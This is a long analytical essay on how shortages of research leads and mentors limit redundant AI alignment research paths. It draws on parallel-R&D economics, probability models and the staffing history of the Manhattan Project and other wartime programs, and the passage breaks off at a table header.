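# Talent and mentorship scarcity as a limit on redundant alignment research paths

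## What are redundant research paths, and what can limit them?

AI alignment research is the search for techniques that keep AI systems from causing harm, especially the catastrophic harm that highly capable systems might cause. Teams inside companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do some of it, and nonprofits, university groups, government institutes and grant-funded independent researchers do the rest. The field is small, but nobody seems to know its exact size. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing about hiring, found no reliable headcount for 2026 and used an estimate from 2023 instead.

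Researchers tend to work within an agenda, a connected set of research questions based on one idea of how to achieve alignment. One example is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge and training rewards the winner. The hope is that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Another is interpretability, which tries to understand what goes on inside a model. Nobody can yet show that any of these agendas will work. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) starts from the premise that every known technique might fail under some conditions.

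A redundant research path is a second, separately led attempt at the same required result, which a program keeps going in case the first attempt fails. Adding six people under the first path's leader may speed up that path, but it doesn't create another one.

Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied redundant research paths in the 1950s under the name of parallel approaches. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) says that working in parallel gives a manager better information for the eventual choice, keeps options open, and hedges against an unsatisfactory outcome. The alternative is to work in sequence, committing to the most promising approach and turning to another only if it fails. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), which revisits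 this literature through the Manhattan Project, repeats the economist Richard Nelson's point that parallel paths follow different designs rather than copying one another.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose k paths lead to the same result and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

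1 − (1 − p)^k

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, writes the same expression as 1 − q^N, where q is the chance that a single approach fails and N is the number of approaches. If each approach has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 50% with one path, 75% with two, and 87.5% with three. Each further path adds half as much as the one before it. According to Lenfle, RAND's researchers thought the value of extra trials dropped quickly beyond three or four.

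A conjunctive program is one that succeeds only if every one of its required parts succeeds. Reliability engineers have a standard treatment for this, which NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* sets out (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology). For components that must all work, multiply the reliabilities. For components that back each other up, multiply the chances of failure. A system that mixes the two yields to the two rules in turn. With n required parts and k paths for each part, the program succeeds with probability

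[1 − (1 − p)^k]^n

If a research program needs all three of its parts to succeed, and each part has a single path with a 50% chance of working, the program succeeds 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). With two independent paths for each part, each part succeeds 75% of the time, and the program succeeds about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

| Paths per part | Chance that a given part succeeds | Chance that all three parts succeed | Separately led paths needed |
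|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 3 |
| 2 | 75% | 42% | 6 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 67% | 9 |
| 4 | 94% | 82% | 12 |

A second path for one part of the program adds more when the other parts have one too. Giving one of the three parts a second path raises the program's chance of success from 12.5% to just under 19%. Adding one for another part raises it to 28%, and adding one for the last part raises it to 42%. Each addition multiplies the chance by 1.5 (in general by 2 − p, where p is one path's chance of success), so the last adds more percentage points than the first. A program that can staff redundancy in only one part therefore gains rather little.

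Whether the parts are interchangeable also matters. Two complete three-part programs that run side by side and share nothing use the same six paths but have only about a 23% chance of success (1 − 0.875^2). The 42% figure assumes that any success on one part can combine with any success on the others. Alignment techniques don't always combine this way. Dung and Mai consider interpretability-based methods and training on human feedback largely compatible with each other and with how companies now build models. Debate rests on a different premise, that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and they think fitting it into current practice would take much more research.

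It is unsettled how far alignment is conjunctive. If each technique is meant to suffice by itself, the whole field looks like one required part with many paths to it. But a single agenda can also depend on several conditions that must all hold. According to Dung and Mai, debate works only if the debaters do not collude against the judge, if judging an answer is easier than producing one, and if honesty learned in training carries over to new situations.

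Both formulas assume that the paths are independent, and this is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Dung and Mai illustrate why independence matters using several protections on one AI system, but the same arithmetic applies to research paths. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently. If they all fail in exactly the same circumstances, the risk is 10%, which is worse than using a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

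Most real cases presumably lie in between. Suppose the two paths to a part share a premise that has an 80% chance of being true, and each path has a 62.5% chance of working if it is. Each path still succeeds half the time, but the pair succeeds 69% of the time, compared with 75% for independent paths. A program of three such parts, each with its own shared premise, succeeds about 32% of the time, down from 42%. Decorrelated paths, which tend not to fail for the same reason, are therefore worth more. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques on seven general ways of failing and found that three techniques that are easy to add to current models share almost all of these failure modes. They call the analysis exploratory, and it rests more on argument than on experiments.

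### What a second path costs

Nelson's best-known illustration, which Scherer retells, concerns a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 0.4 probability of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. Building one prototype leads to an expected total of $90 million and 58 months. Building two at once and continuing with the better one reduces this to $88 million and 50.8 months. The second path saves more than it costs because it makes the expensive outcome less likely.

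Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one at a time. A program that builds up to three prototypes this way, starting another only if the last one is unsatisfactory, has an expected cost of $80.4 million and an expected duration of 65.7 months. Parallel paths therefore mostly save time, and they make the most sense when speed matters most.

In this example, the only limits are money and time. A second design team is available as soon as someone pays for it, and adding it doesn't change the first team's odds. Whether this is true of a given program depends on its binding constraint, which is the input that would raise output most if increased, given the current amounts of the others. That constraint may be money, a material, a machine, or people with a particular skill.

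Alder and Birch are two invented organizations. Alder has $6 million and wants to hire three people to open new research directions. It has advertised twice in eighteen months, but none of its 200 applicants had ever chosen a research question and seen it through without supervision. Birch has four researchers and enough money for salaries until June. Two people who have led projects elsewhere have offered to start next month, but Birch has had to put them off. If each organization received another $1 million, Birch would have two new research directions by the summer, while Alder would have $7 million but still no one to open a new direction.

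Birch is funding-constrained. Suitable people are already available, so it could immediately do more good work if it had more money. Alder is talent-constrained because it lacks suitable people, and more money wouldn't help it do much more good work. *Talent vs. funding constraints*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, uses a similar pair of organizations and treats the difference as a matter of degree.

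Alder could still solve its problem by doubling its salaries and hiring someone who already leads a project at a third organization, but the field would have the same number of leaders as before. That total determines how many separately led paths can run at the same time, and more money may not quickly increase it.

### Research leads, contributors and mentors

Alder lacks research leads, who can choose a research direction and lead work on it without supervision. Research contributors do skilled work on a direction that a lead has set. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022) takes this distinction largely from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. Organizations expect leads to add value mainly by choosing good projects and running them, and contributors mainly by executing projects quickly. The roles overlap, since leads need some skill in execution and contributors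 need some judgment about what to do next. Some employers don't distinguish the two in job titles.

Contributors can speed up an existing research path, but adding a redundant one requires a lead. In 31 interviews for a 2024 report on the talent needs of safety teams, yams, Jones and colleagues found that most small research organizations grew up around their founder's vision and have very little interest in hiring a second person with a vision of their own. Each of these organizations therefore represents roughly one path.

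Scarcity can differ between the two levels within a team. Suppose Birch gets its money, and one of its new leads has time to supervise four junior researchers well but a budget for only two. She is funding-constrained at the junior level, because with more money she could hire two more juniors and supervise them well. If she hired a fifth, nobody would have time to supervise that person, and the binding constraint would be her time rather than her budget. Mentorship capacity is the number of junior researchers that the available senior people can supervise well at one time, and here it is four however much money Birch raises.

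The field seems to have too few senior people to supervise its junior researchers. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship where junior researchers spend some months on a project under a mentor, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described plenty of talented juniors but a shortage of supervisors. Even organizations with enough money could assign each senior researcher only a limited number of juniors before quality suffered. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion about technical research, but it acknowledges relying heavily on material from MATS, so it provides only weak independent support. However, yams and colleagues describe organizations with fewer than ten staff as generally funding-constrained, so the main constraint varies between organizations.

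Courses can teach much of what a contributor needs, such as programming and the basics of machine learning, but training a lead takes longer. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research* tells strong software engineers that they could apply for contributor roles in experimental work now, even without a background in machine learning. For people who hope to become leads, it suggests a doctorate at a top machine learning department, which takes years.

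A lead also needs what is usually called research taste, which MATS Research defines as the ability to identify promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. This is hard to teach in a course because exercises need known answers, and the skill is in judging questions that have none yet. A mentor can read a student's plan and point out that the experiment would give the same result whether or not the hypothesis is true, or that the plan would take two years when the student has three months. Without a mentor, the student might discover these problems only later, after more wasted work. In theoretical alignment work, the student might never discover them because, as Rogers-Smith notes, there is little feedback from reality. He thinks the most important thing for becoming a good lead is mentorship from a great researcher, together with the chance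 to practice research in a good environment.

The interviews by yams and colleagues support this view. Interviewees repeatedly told them that study and experiments alone do not fully develop the conceptual skill behind new agendas, and that people who have this skill keep testing their ideas by arguing with others in the field. The report also describes the work between fellow and mentor as the most valuable part of the MATS program. MATS is a mentorship program, so this evidence deserves somewhat less weight, but Rogers-Smith had reached a similar view two years earlier.

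Unlike a course, a mentor can also find out over months whether somebody can work independently, and other employers trust that judgment. Hiring managers told MATS Research that they learn far more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague who has, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Identifying future research leads therefore takes up current leads' time, just as training them does.

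The calculation from 12.5% to 42% holds p fixed while the number of paths doubles from three to six, just as Nelson's second prototype doesn't change the first one's odds. That is reasonable where money brings in new research leads. Where it doesn't, a second path may have to take its leads and mentors from the first. This could lower the first path's odds, since a path may well have a critical mass, the minimum number of research leads it needs to make useful progress.

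## Were wartime and crash programs limited by money and materials?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, is the standard example of a program that pursued several routes to one goal. It is also the wartime effort people usually invoke when they want a crash program for some other problem, according to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022). The project duplicated factories on an enormous scale, but it is less clear whether it also duplicated research leads. If it built extra plants with money and steel but had only one set of leading physicists, it is a poor guide to what a second research path requires.

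### Several routes to one bomb

An atomic bomb needs a material in which each splitting atom sets off others fast enough to cause an explosion. By 1941 there were two candidates, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the much more common uranium-238, so engineers had to separate them using a difference in mass of about one percent. Plutonium avoids that problem because a nuclear reactor (then called a "pile") makes it from uranium-238, and chemists can then extract it by chemical means.

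University groups were working on several methods of separating uranium isotopes before the Manhattan Project existed to employ them. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history, describes four methods. The electromagnetic method sends charged atoms through a magnetic field, which deflects the lighter ones more. Gaseous diffusion repeatedly passes a uranium gas through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more easily. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the lighter isotope collects near the center. In liquid thermal diffusion, a uranium compound fills the gap between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter isotope drifts toward the hot wall and rises.

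There was also a choice of bomb design. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of material into another. An implosion bomb uses explosives to squeeze a single piece evenly from all sides until a chain reaction starts.

| Route | Early work | What the project did with it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Jesse Beams at Virginia, by 1940 | Dropped it in November 1942 | Vibration kept breaking the parts, and a plant would have needed tens of thousands of machines |
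| Electromagnetic separation | Alfred Nier at Minnesota, by 1940; Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley from 1941 | Chose it for a full-scale plant in November 1942 and doubled the plant in 1943 | It was already producing samples, and then the estimate of how much material a bomb needed tripled |
| Gaseous diffusion | British researchers; John Dunning at Columbia from late 1940 | Chose it for a full-scale plant in November 1942, then cut its role in late summer 1943 | The theory was sound, but nobody could make a good enough barrier |
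| Liquid thermal diffusion | Philip Abelson at the Carnegie Institution, by 1940, and later for the Navy | Passed it over in 1942, then built a plant in 1944 | The other uranium plants were in trouble, and a steam supply was nearly ready |
| Plutonium production | Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard's pile work at Columbia from 1939; Glenn Seaborg's chemistry at Berkeley from 1941 | Chose it for full-scale plants in November 1942 and had its first plutonium for bomb work in February 1945 | It used the plentiful isotope |
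| Uranium gun | Los Alamos, 1943 | Froze the design in February 1945 | Measurements and field tests went well |
| Plutonium gun | Los Alamos, 1943 | Dropped it in July 1944 | An unwanted isotope would have set the bomb off too early |
| Implosion | Seth Neddermeyer at Los Alamos, 1943 | Gave it low priority, then reorganized the laboratory around it in summer 1944 | It had become the only way to use plutonium |

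In May 1942 the committee in charge of uranium research compared the centrifuge, gaseous diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the pile. It couldn't pick a front-runner, so it recommended taking all four through pilot plants and into production planning. Money was readily available by then, as Gosling notes, and the outcome of the war might have depended on the choice. Gross and Sampat count five methods at this stage because they list heavy-water and graphite piles separately.

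General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took over in September 1942, wanted whichever methods could produce a bomb soonest. He tried to settle the choice with the November decisions, but a review committee he appointed a few days later moved gaseous diffusion to first place and recommended only a small electromagnetic plant. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior figure in wartime research, disagreed because only the electromagnetic method could yield enriched uranium before its plant was complete, and they compromised. Expert opinion about the best route changed more than once in two months, which is a decent argument for having kept several open.

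None of the uranium plants then worked as its designers had hoped. The first section of the electromagnetic plant, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, had short circuits in its magnets, and Groves shut it down in December 1943. The gaseous diffusion plant nearby still had no usable barrier. In April 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, told Groves about Abelson's thermal diffusion work, which the Navy had kept funding after the project passed it over. Groves built a copy of Abelson's plant with about twenty times as many columns, using steam from the power station meant for the gaseous diffusion plant.

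By the winter of 1944–45, the three uranium plants worked more like a production line than a set of backups. The two diffusion plants enriched uranium slightly, and the electromagnetic plant finished the job. Strict redundancy, where either path alone would be enough, remained mainly between uranium and plutonium. The uranium plants could be combined because slightly enriched uranium is useful feed whichever plant it comes from, so a method that fell well short of its original goal could still contribute. Two partly successful alignment techniques might not combine as easily.

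### What money and materials could buy

A shortage of money held the work back at first. The government's first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000, and Lawrence spent much of early 1941 complaining about the pace. That changed once the United States entered the war. By spring 1942, according to Gosling, the program had a clear goal and plenty of money but too little time. In October, Groves told the Chicago scientists that time was worth more than money, and that they should pursue more than one pile design if none stood out.

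The project eventually spent about $2.2 billion, and less than 1% of that went to the early research. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency that ran the fission work until May 1943, awarded just over 100 research contracts worth $19 million in total, according to Gross and Sampat. That figure leaves out Los Alamos and the research that the Army paid for later, so it understates the share that went to science, but the gap between research and total spending is still large. By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month, enough to cover all of OSRD's fission contracts in under a week.

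The project's budget had begun to shift from research toward engineering and construction before Groves arrived. The plan for 1943 gave the Army about $54 million for process development, engineering design, materials and sites, and left about $30 million for university research and pilot plants. Most of the work that followed was construction and heavy industry. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge, which had the uranium plants, used one-seventh of the country's electric power and had a population of 75,000. Hanford in Washington State, where the project made plutonium in quantity, reached a population of 50,000.

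Materials were a more persistent problem than money for the Manhattan Project. Priority ratings determined who received scarce supplies, and in summer 1942 poor coordination between the scientists and the Army hampered attempts to get a higher one. Groves obtained a better rating within two days of his appointment. Even so, shortages of uranium and graphite delayed the first experimental pile. Shortages of electronic tubes, generators and other equipment were the most serious threat to the electromagnetic plant's schedule. In mid-1944 Hanford didn't have enough of the canned uranium slugs its piles used as fuel.

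The best-known shortage was of copper. The electromagnetic plant needed so much for its magnet coils that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to use instead. The Army had the ingenuity and authority to work around this material constraint. Silver conducts electricity well, the Treasury had a large unused stock, and the loan took nothing away from other weapons programs.

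Training could also relieve some labor shortages within months. Oak Ridge was always short of skilled construction workers, but its electromagnetic plant hired and trained almost 5,000 operating and maintenance staff during the summer and fall of 1943. Many of the people watching its control panels were young women just out of East Tennessee high schools.

Spare capacity could also protect a plant, and it took extra materials and cautious engineering rather than more scientists. The first large pile at Hanford started up in September 1944 and shut itself down within two days, because it was producing a form of xenon that absorbed the neutrons it needed. DuPont, the chemical company that built it, had installed many extra fuel tubes over the objections of scientists who thought this excessive. Filling those tubes gave the pile enough power to overcome the xenon.

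### The competition for physicists

Physicists were harder to find, because most of the best were already busy. Gross and Sampat describe OSRD's budget as effectively unrestricted and write that the agency set priorities among its projects to ration manpower more than funding. By October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, its research had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists, according to figures they take from Stewart's 1948 history of the agency. Involvement need not have meant full-time work, and Gross and Sampat warn that participants' accounts may not be fully objective, but the figures suggest that few senior physicists were left to recruit.

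The bomb project competed for scientists mainly with radar research. OSRD had opened a radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 1940, more than two years before Los Alamos. The laboratory started with about 20 scientists and grew to nearly 4,000 people. In November 1942 Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that the bomb work would be impossible without substantially more personnel. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *University Partners* (2014), he reported two months later that only one of the men he had approached had agreed to come. This was Robert Bacher, a Cornell physicist working at the radar laboratory.

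Isidor Rabi, whom Oppenheimer also wanted from the radar laboratory, refused to leave it and became a consultant to Los Alamos instead. This was a reasonable way to share a scarce person, because a consultant can review other people's plans and catch mistakes, which is a good part of what a senior scientist contributes. But a consultant can't run a division from the other side of the country. People who had moved to Los Alamos led all four of its technical divisions in 1943.

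Oppenheimer eventually assembled an outstanding staff, partly by taking over teams whose own work had stopped. Robert Wilson's group at Princeton had been developing the isotron, another electromagnetic method of separating uranium, until Lawrence closed it down in favor of his own. Wilson later described his group as "a research team without a problem", and the whole group moved to Los Alamos. Closing the isotron project had thus supplied Los Alamos with a leader and a trained team. The move also upset Henry Smyth, who was in charge of the Princeton group and had not heard that he was losing his best physicists. After he protested, Conant promised to approach heads of departments and laboratories before Oppenheimer recruited from them.

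Other scientists were needed where they already worked. Fermi's work in Chicago kept him from joining Los Alamos until 1944. Chicago was also short of people. When DuPont asked the Chicago scientists to operate a trial plutonium plant at Oak Ridge in early 1943, their director, Arthur Compton, held back, saying he didn't have enough technical staff. His scientists also disliked working under DuPont, so the shortage may not have been his only reason. He eventually agreed because DuPont lacked the expertise to run the plant alone. There was enough money for the plant, but it needed the same specialists as the work in Chicago.

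### How Los Alamos staffed its second design

Implosion is the part of the Manhattan Project that most resembles a redundant research path. It had the same goal as the plutonium gun but relied on different physics, and it had its own champion in Neddermeyer. For most of 1943 it was a very small effort. William Parsons, the naval officer who led the ordnance division, preferred the more familiar gun, and Neddermeyer's early tests attracted relatively little attention.

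Late that year the mathematician John von Neumann visited and suggested that a much faster implosion would be more symmetrical, need less plutonium, and tolerate impurities. Oppenheimer was excited and gave the work to George Kistiakowsky. From early 1944 Parsons had two deputies, Edwin McMillan for the gun program and Kistiakowsky for implosion, so for a short time the laboratory had two separately led attempts at a plutonium bomb.

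The plutonium gun design failed in July 1944 because plutonium from the trial reactor at Oak Ridge contained plutonium-240, which would have set off a premature reaction and melted the two pieces of plutonium before they met. Implosion still looked unlikely to work, but without it all of Hanford's plutonium would have been useless for the war. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory within weeks.

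According to the staff lists in the Physics History Network's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*, Bacher moved from head of experimental physics to head of a new weapon physics division. Seven of its ten groups went to people who had already led groups elsewhere in the laboratory, including McMillan, who came from the gun program, and Bruno Rossi, who had been responsible for detectors. Wilson took over what remained of experimental physics and kept his old cyclotron group as well. The laboratory had no reserve of senior physicists to call on when the gun failed, so it reassigned the ones it had.

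By contrast, of the 14 people who led groups in the other new division, for explosives, over the following year, only two had led groups at Los Alamos before. Several were military officers. Los Alamos could evidently find new group leaders when the job was narrow enough, such as inspecting explosive charges or photographing implosions with flash X-rays. A list of names can't show how much freedom each of them had, but Kistiakowsky set the division's direction, so many of its group leaders were probably closer to research contributors than to research leads.

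Even a side project could take a leader away from the main one. Edward Teller was in charge of the theoretical work on implosion until June 1944, when he left to study the hydrogen bomb with his own group. The hydrogen bomb was a different weapon, so this was not a redundant path, but Teller still had to be replaced. Rudolf Peierls was available to take over because Britain had sent a group of scientists to Los Alamos at the start of the year.

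The larger effort needed more people of every kind. Gosling lists personnel shortages, "particularly of physicists", among Oppenheimer's difficulties at this stage. In fall 1944 Conant sent Los Alamos as many scientists as Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare. He also hired every civilian machinist he could find and arranged for enlisted men from the Army's Special Engineering Detachment to supplement the workforce. Gosling credits these changes with keeping the laboratory on track.

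The Chicago laboratory could spare scientists because its main job was over. Once production was under way at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the physicists who had designed the first piles served mostly as consultants to DuPont. Samuel Allison stopped being the laboratory's director in November 1944, and by the following spring he was on the three-man committee that pushed the implosion bomb to completion. The project met its late demand for senior people largely by moving them from an earlier stage, which a program couldn't do if all its stages needed their leaders at the same time.

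Continuing implosion research in 1943 took only Neddermeyer and a small group. It needed many research leads only once it had to succeed, and by then the failure of the plutonium gun design had freed some of them. This is an encouraging precedent for small backup efforts, but it depended on skills that carried over quickly from one approach to the other and on a director who could move people as he chose.

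### Duplicated effort in other wartime research

The bomb was one of dozens of programs that OSRD started, and others also pursued rival approaches. Gross and Sampat find that the agency did this where uncertainty was high, accepting the extra cost for speed and a better chance of success. Its medical committee supported both growing penicillin from mold and synthesizing it chemically. Growing it was mainly a production problem, while synthesis still required research because nobody yet knew the structure of the molecule.

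Work on both natural and synthetic penicillin could start without first training anyone to lead it. Nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture worked on synthesis. Several of the companies had already begun, so the committee gave them unfunded token contracts, mainly to settle patent rights and keep information circulating. Natural penicillin was far more successful. Its monthly output rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945, and the committee shut down the synthetic program.

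Having two routes may have done some harm. Companies were reportedly slower to invest in plants for natural penicillin while synthesis might still make those plants obsolete. A second path can therefore weaken the first even when they don't compete for staff or money.

The search for malaria drugs was broader still. The committee supported research or testing on more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans. These were parallel attempts in a sense, but trying another compound doesn't require another person with their own research direction. A program can therefore need far fewer research leads than the number of things it tries at once.

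For radar, by contrast, OSRD kept most of the work in a single laboratory at MIT and improved the technology step by step. When it was suggested that the laboratory had grown too large and should be divided among several universities, OSRD decided that this would make it less efficient and create security and coordination problems. Radar was a system of closely connected parts, and its basic science was more mature than that of fission, so there was less to gain from separate attempts.

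OSRD's way of choosing contractors helps explain how it could pursue rival approaches. It began in 1940 by surveying universities' facilities, research staff and current work, and it preferred institutions that needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment. Additional approaches usually went to institutions that already had someone to lead them. The agency paid for established scientists' time and had little need to train new ones, since it expected results within the war.

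### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's program to develop COVID-19 vaccines, explicitly took the Manhattan Project as its model. Gross and Sampat see a real resemblance to the fission work. The government played a large part in deciding which technologies to pursue, companies developed and tested several vaccine candidates in parallel, and manufacturers built production capacity before anyone knew which candidates would work. The money mostly served to save time, since having a factory ready when a vaccine succeeds saves months, though the factory is wasted if the vaccine fails.

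By 2020, the expertise already existed in a large pharmaceutical industry spread around the world, whereas only a handful of companies were qualified to take part in OSRD's medical research in the 1940s. Each company with a vaccine candidate had its own scientists and managers, so paying for one more candidate did not take leaders away from another. The vaccine program was therefore limited by funding, at least as far as research leadership was concerned.

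The rest of the pandemic response was less well supplied. Gross and Sampat argue that drugs, diagnostic tests and hospital practice would have benefited from the same central coordination. They say agencies such as the National Institutes of Health were slow to turn to the new problems, partly because of bureaucracy and a system that waits for researchers to propose projects. Their 2021 paper, *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, treats the choice between concentrated and distributed funding as one of the basic tradeoffs in a crisis. Distributing the money is much easier when many capable groups already exist.

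### Duplicated plants and duplicated leadership

The premise that money and materials were the limit holds up fairly well for production plants from 1942 onward, if time and skilled labor are included. Each extra plant needed engineers and managers, but American industry had a reasonable supply of both. Different companies could take the lead on different plants: Tennessee Eastman operated the electromagnetic plant, Union Carbide got gaseous diffusion working, H. K. Ferguson built the thermal diffusion plant, and DuPont handled plutonium.

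The premise that money and materials were the main limits fits the research less well. The project began with people to lead several lines of research because Lawrence, Dunning, Beams, Abelson and Fermi had each taken up a method before the government was spending much money on any of them. Continuing those methods in parallel mostly required money. Starting a laboratory from nothing was much harder, and Los Alamos had to take people from radar work, Chicago and discontinued methods.

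It is hard to say how much the shortage of physicists delayed the bomb. Los Alamos froze the design of the uranium bomb in February 1945, about six months before the delivery date Groves had promised, which suggests that the supply of enriched uranium, not of physicists, held up this weapon. For the plutonium bomb, the design and the material seem to have been ready at about the same time. Los Alamos settled on an implosion design in March, plutonium began to arrive in quantity in May, and the test took place on July 16. More physicists might have finished the design sooner, but the test could not have happened much earlier without more plutonium.

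The engineering precedents give a fair idea of what a second plant costs. They are much less useful for estimating what it takes to start a second research direction when nobody suitable is already working on one, because the wartime programs seldom had to do that. They found leads who were already attached to a method of their own, or took them from work that was ending.

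## When does a shortage of research leads make a second path more costly?

Richard Nelson made the classic case for parallel paths in a 1961 paper on uncertainty and learning in research and development. He argued that early work on a design costs little compared with the value of what it reveals, so a program should start several designs, compare the early results, and finish only the best. *Parallel Experimentation and Evolutionary Analogies* (Ellerman 2003) quotes Nelson citing the atomic bomb as a spectacular success for this strategy. He added that the strategy was standard practice in several leading industrial laboratories and extremely common in agricultural and medical research.

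His fighter aircraft example, in which a second prototype more than paid for itself, shows how far the argument goes. Scherer reports that Nelson also put a price of $1 million on each month of delay, which made three prototypes the best choice. Working through his assumptions gives these figures:

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost with delay included |
|---|---|---|---|
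| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

Nelson assumes that a project can pay for extra teams without weakening the first. This matters because the second prototype costs $10 million and reduces expected later spending by $12 million, a net saving of only $2 million. Suppose the second team has to take engineers from the first, and each design's chance of being good falls from 0.40 to 0.36. The expected total cost with two prototypes is then about $90.5 million, slightly more than with one, although two still save nearly six months.

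In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND memorandum, Nelson (1959) recommends parallel projects most clearly when the program needs a large technical advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the complete system. Alignment research seems to meet the first two conditions. It may also meet the third if one counts only money, since exploring a new agenda may cost little, but research leads may be the scarcest resource at this stage. An early path needs at least one lead, though it need not take many, as Neddermeyer's small implosion group shows.

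### A model that counts leads instead of money

The model below is illustrative. Nobody has measured its parameters for alignment research, and Nelson considered even his own model too crude to give reliable numbers. Suppose a path with L research leads succeeds with probability

q(1 − e^(−aL))

Here q is the chance that the path can work, however many people join it. The expression in brackets is the chance that L leads will find the solution if the path can work, and a determines how quickly this chance rises with more leads. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, used a function of the same form to study how a scientific community should divide a fixed workforce between two methods.

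Take q = 0.5 and a = 0.3. On a path that can work, one lead has a 26% chance of success, three have 59%, and six have 83%. A program that starts with six leads then has these options:

- Keep all six on one path. The chance of success is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−1.8)) = 0.5 × 0.835 = 0.42.
- Hire six more for a second, independent path. Each path fails with probability 0.583, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.583² = 0.66.
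- Hire six more and put them on the first path. The chance is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−3.6)) = 0.5 × 0.973 = 0.49.
- Divide the original six between two paths. Each succeeds with probability 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.9)) = 0.297, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.703² = 0.51.

Splitting twelve leads evenly between two paths works slightly better than putting all twelve on one, because adding people can't make an unworkable idea succeed. Scarcity still reduces the benefit of a second path. A program that can hire gains 24 percentage points from adding one, while a program that can only divide its existing leads gains 9. The smaller gain is still worthwhile because it requires no extra leads.

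That result assumes a path takes no work to set up. In practice, somebody has to raise money, hire, train newcomers, and read everyone's plans. Suppose this takes up the work of two leads on each path, however large the path is. A single path of six then has four leads' worth of research, and its chance of success is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−1.2)) = 0.35. Hiring six more leads for a second path raises the chance that at least one path succeeds to 1 − 0.651² = 0.58. Dividing the original six instead leaves each path with one lead's worth of research and a 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.3)) = 0.13 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.870² = 0.24, lower than the 0.35 for a single path.

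| Arrangement | Total leads | No set-up loss | Two leads' work lost per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path of six | 6 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| One path of twelve | 12 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Two paths of six | 12 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Two paths of three | 6 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

The set-up loss only reduces the gain from hiring for a second path from 24 points to 23. But if a program has to divide its existing leads, the same loss turns a 9-point gain into an 11-point drop. With six leads, dividing them breaks even when each path loses just over one lead's work.

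Ellerman imagines how someone might argue for pursuing one approach at a time. The usual advice against putting all your eggs in one basket assumes that carrying more baskets doesn't make you more likely to drop one. If you can only watch one basket properly, you may lose fewer eggs by putting them all in it. Ellerman favors parallel experiments when nobody knows which approach is best, but the argument about limited attention applies rather well to mentors.

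### What a second path protects against

With no set-up loss, the gain from dividing L leads equally between two independent paths simplifies to

q(1 − q)(1 − e^(−aL/2))²

For six leads this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.593², or about 0.09, which matches the difference between 0.42 and 0.51. The factor q(1 − q) is largest when q is 0.5, so dividing a given number of leads helps most when each path is as likely to be workable as not.

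If q = 1, the gain is zero. Both paths are then certain to work given enough effort, so success depends only on whether somebody finds the solution in time. Each lead has a 26% chance of finding it, whichever group they are in. Six leads together fail with probability e^(−1.8), and two groups of three both fail with the same probability, e^(−0.9) × e^(−0.9). The chance of success is 0.83 either way. Any set-up loss then makes dividing the leads worse. If each path loses two leads' work, the chance of success is 0.70 for one path and 0.45 for two.

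The gain also depends on whether the paths are independent. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) complain that economic models of parallel research often assume independence, and they consider perfect correlation an equally unsatisfactory extreme. They note that projects may even be negatively correlated, because basic research sometimes has only one right way to proceed and nobody knows in advance which it is. The next table covers these cases for two paths that each have a 50% chance of being workable. Whether one path is workable may be correlated with whether the other is, but if both are workable, the two groups still find or miss the solution independently.

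| Which paths can work? | Hire six more | Divide six | Hire six more, with set-up loss | Divide six, with set-up loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
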